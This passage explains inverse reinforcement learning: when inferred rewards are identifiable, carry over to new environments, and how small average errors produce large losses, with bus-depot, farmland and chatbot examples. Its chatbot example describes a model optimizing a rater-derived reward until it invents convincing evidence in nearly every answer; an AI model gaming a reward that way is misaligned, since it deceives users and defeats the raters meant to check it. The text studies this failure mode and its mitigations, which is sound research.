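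The result requires the demonstrator's own transition probabilities and discount factor. The bus depot example shows what happens without them. The manager replaces 10% of good engines and 50% of worn ones, and may receive a credit for each worn engine. One policy replaces every worn engine, and another never replaces any. Both start with a good engine and keep all good engines running. The original engines always wear out in a month, while the sturdier ones have a 50% chance of doing so.

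| Reward function that fits the manager's behaviour | Advantage of replacing worn engines, original engines | Advantage with sturdier engines |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for a worn engine | 2.51 | 6.66 |
| Credit of 4 for a worn engine | 2.51 | −2.48 |
| Logarithm of the policy | 2.51 | 2.99 |

With the original engines, all three rewards give the same advantage to two decimal places. With sturdier engines, a machine that optimized the first or third reward would replace worn engines, which would be a mistake if the true credit were 4.

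The logarithm of the policy is an unreliable reward in new environments because it attributes the value of a destination to the action that leads there. Suppose someone chooses action b over action a because b leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 0.2 at every step. Going there is worth 1.8 and a is worth 1, so b is better by 0.8. The logarithm of the policy assigns this whole advantage to b itself, so it would still rank b higher if b stopped leading anywhere rewarding.

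Economists have worked out in more detail which changes an observer can predict. The data determine the difference between the value of always taking one action and the value of always taking another. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) show that some forecasts depend on the rewards only through such differences, so in those cases every reward that fits the data gives the same forecast.

| Change | Does past behaviour determine the response? |
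|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Removing an action, if nothing else changes | Yes |
| Multiplying all rewards by the same number | Yes |
| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Generally not |
| Adding an action | Only if its reward and its consequences are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Generally not |

A percentage change is a problem because its size depends on the unknown reward. When head office doubles the credit for worn engines, nothing changes if the credit was 0. If it was 2.2, the share of worn engines that the manager replaces rises from 50% to 79%.

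An observer who can predict how people will respond to a change in rewards can't always tell how much better off they will be. For example, the observer can forecast behaviour after all rewards double, but the gain in welfare depends on the original level of the rewards, which can't be inferred from the behaviour.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two versions of a model of how American landowners decide each year whether to plant crops. One version set some of the costs of switching land use to zero, as an earlier study had done. The other used farmland resale prices to measure the value of owning a field in different states. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions when replanting became more expensive, as it would under a fertilizer tax. The price data also led the researchers to reject the zero switching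 costs.

In a simulated market, the same researchers wrongly assumed that a firm had no fixed costs. The model still fitted the firm's original behaviour perfectly, but only by inferring high profits, high entry costs and a high resale value for the firm's assets. When a subsidy covered a percentage of entry costs, repeatedly entering and leaving the market appeared profitable under the inferred reward, so a machine running the firm to maximize that reward would have an incentive to do so.

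### When a reward carries over to a new environment

Watching demonstrators in several environments can narrow down the reward enough to use it in another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for this when softmax demonstrators share a reward function and plan for their own future noise. Every reward that fits two such demonstrators, each in a different environment, leads to the right policy in a third environment if and only if watching such a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

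The observer can test this condition before the machine acts, using only the transition probabilities and discount factors. The observer first writes the equations that link the unknown state values in the two observed environments. The rank of their matrix is the number of independent equations. The third environment adds one unknown value for each of the n states, and the reward carries over if including that environment raises the rank by exactly n.

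In the example with states 0, 1 and 2, suppose the observer also watches a demonstrator for whom b leads to state 1. With σ = 1, this person would choose a 73% of the time under the true reward and 31% under the shaped one. The new observations therefore rule out the shaped reward and any other that gives states 1 and 2 different potentials. Under all remaining rewards, a is better than b by 1, whichever of the two end states each action leads to.

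The demonstrator's choices in the two environments still don't determine the reward function. Adding 1 to the rewards of both actions in state 0 changes no choice in either environment, because the demonstrator always leaves that state immediately. The change would matter in a third environment where b led back to state 0. A machine with the altered reward would choose b forever, collecting 1 each time, and would never earn the true reward from a. The rank test would have flagged this environment in advance.

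Some parts of a reward can't be identified no matter how many people the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that people's actions don't affect, such as the weather. People can't choose the weather, so their behaviour doesn't show how much they enjoy sunshine for its own sake. A machine that can't change the weather either doesn't need this information to choose its actions.

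In one simulation, wind pushed an agent around a 400-state grid. Demonstrators in four wind patterns were enough to find the best policy for other patterns, although the reward function remained unidentified. Adding more demonstrators did not help. In a model of business investment, demonstrations with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 carried over to shocks of size 0.6. Environments that look very different can therefore pass the test, even though a small change such as the new destination for b can fail it.

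In practice, transition probabilities are estimates, and tiny errors in them can change the rank of the matrix used to test whether two environments identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues offer a stricter test, which requires a margin larger than the possible estimation error. Neither test can detect a wrong model of how the demonstrators plan, or two demonstrators who want different things.

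### Small average errors and large losses

So far we have assumed that the inferred reward fits the demonstrator perfectly. In practice it will contain errors, which developers usually measure as an average over the kind of behaviour they have recorded. That average can be low even when the reward is very wrong about a rare behaviour, and a machine optimizing the reward may then start doing that behaviour all the time.

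Suppose a developer infers a reward function from ratings of a chatbot's answers. The true reward is 0.5 for ordinary answers, 0.8 for careful ones, and 0 for answers with convincing but invented evidence. The raters can't tell that the evidence is invented, so the inferred reward for those answers is 1. The inferred reward is correct for the other two kinds.

| Kind of answer | Share of recorded answers | True reward | Inferred reward |
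|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 9.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Invented evidence | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is only 0.001, but a chatbot that fully optimizes the inferred reward will invent evidence in every answer and earn no true reward, a regret of 0.8.

A short argument shows what would prevent this. Let ε be the average size of the error on the recorded data. If a policy does nothing more than C times as often as it occurs in the data, the inferred reward misjudges the policy's average reward by at most Cε. Call this factor C₁ for the machine's policy and C₂ for the truly best one. Since the machine chose the policy that the inferred reward ranks highest,

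regret ≤ (C₁ + C₂)ε

Always inventing evidence makes that action 1,000 times as common as it is in the data, so C₁ = 1,000 and the formula allows a regret of about 1. If each action makes up at least a fraction p of the data, both factors are at most 1/p and the regret is at most 2ε/p. With 1,000 equally common actions, guaranteeing a regret below 0.01 would require an average error ε below 0.000005.

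Demonstrations tend to provide the least data where mistakes would be worst. If two actions differ in value by 10, a softmax demonstrator with σ = 1 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. An observer with a record of 10,000 such choices will probably never see the worse action chosen, and will have to rely on an assumed formula to estimate how bad it is.

### Repeating one uncertain choice

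In the A/B example, an observer who knew only that the weight d on later payoffs was between 0.4 and 0.9 could place the advantage of A between −0.2 and 0.8. Recommending A once could lose 0.2, while recommending it for a thousand identical choices could lose 200 or gain 800.

Repetition often makes risks more manageable because good and bad luck roughly cancel. If each of the thousand recommendations had an independent, even chance of gaining or losing 0.2, the total would typically be only about 6 from zero. But here every choice depends on the same unknown d, so if one recommendation is wrong, all of them are. A system that gives the same advice to a million people has this problem, unlike a million separate advisers, because their errors would differ.

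Splitting the choices helps a little. The minimax-regret split is 800 to A and 200 to B, which limits the regret to 160 whichever option is better. Waiting for more of the same choices doesn't help at all.

### Staying close to demonstrated behaviour

Developers can limit the damage from a wrong reward by penalizing the machine for moving away from recorded behaviour. A common penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. For a single choice, the best policy then has a simple form:

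new share of an action ∝ old share × exp(inferred reward/λ)

A smaller λ means harder optimization. For the chatbot, the formula gives:

| Penalty λ | Careful answers | Invented evidence | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 35% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
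| 0.02 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Moderate optimization improves the chatbot, but further optimization ruins it. The inferred reward rises with each row of the table, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Even with the best λ, the true reward reaches only 0.68, compared with 0.8 if every answer were careful.

The developer could instead forbid any kind of answer from becoming more than ten times as common as before. The chatbot would then give careful answers 99% of the time and invent evidence 1% of the time, for a true reward of 0.79. Under this limit, the inferred reward can't misjudge any permitted policy by more than 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. But the limit works this well only because careful answers were already fairly common. If they had been only 1% of the record, the limit would have capped them at 10%.

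Limits on how often a machine may take each action also weaken over long sequences. If a demonstrator takes an unusual action one time in ten, six in a row occur once in a million attempts. A machine that may take each of them ten times as often can take all six every time and reach a state that the record barely covers.

Staying close to the demonstrator's behaviour preserves frequent mistakes along with common sense. A machine that stays close to a physician who usually overlooks heart failure will usually overlook it too. In a situation that no demonstrator has faced, the machine has no recorded behaviour to stay close to.

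### Acting on every reward that fits

A machine can also check each decision against the whole identified set. In the changed building, the advantage of a over b is 1 − 0.9h, where h is the unknown difference in potential between states 2 and 1. If the observer has good reason to think that h lies between −1 and 1, the advantage is between 0.1 and 1.9, so a is safe to choose. If h could be 2, the advantage could be −0.8, and a could be the worse choice. A rough limit on the shaping can therefore be enough to show that a choice is safe.

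Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2026) show that, for almost any change to the environment, the number of independent ways in which the forecast behaviour can still vary equals the rank of a known matrix, so the observer can calculate it in advance.

The main drawback of this approach is indecision. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that indecision about treatments often gets worse when there are more to choose from.

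When the set gives no clear answer, the machine could change the demonstrator's behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every reward in the set. It would then never do worse than the demonstrator, provided that the set contains the true reward, which it may not if the observer is wrong about the planner. In the A/B example, the machine would let the person keep choosing A 73% of the time, because B might be better. If every d from 0.4 to 0.9 is equally likely, A is better by 0.3 on average, so this policy forgoes an expected gain of about 81 over a thousand choices.

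### Gathering data that separates the remaining rewards

More data can remove the need for caution only if it is the right kind. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward when each provides information that the other can't. They also find that most sources leave similar ambiguities when the data comes from a single environment, so they recommend collecting data from several environments.

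In the A/B example, the observer needs to know whether d is above or below 0.5. If they raise the worth of B from 2 to 3, a person with d = 0.4 will choose A 65% of the time, and a person with d = 0.6 will choose it 60% of the time. A little over 400 choices would separate these forecasts by two standard errors. The experiment isn't worth running for a single recommendation, because recommending A would lose at most 0.2. But if the experiment lost 5 in total and settled the question, it would be well worth running before a thousand recommendations that could lose 200.

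Direct measurements can do even more. Farmland prices helped in the planting study because they measured the values of the states, which choices alone don't determine. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that one could also measure the average reward that a known policy earns in each state, which the coin-toss anchor assumed to be zero. For example, if a depot had a way to measure what each decision was really worth to the manager, it could decide at random for a few months whether to replace each engine and record those values.

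All of these methods take time, and they expose people to options that may turn out to be worse. They also need assumptions. Raising the value of B is informative only if the value of A stays the same, and a land price measures what a field is worth to its owner only if the market works roughly as modeled. The rewards of disastrous actions are the hardest to learn this way, because demonstrators avoid those actions and nobody should try them to see how bad they are.
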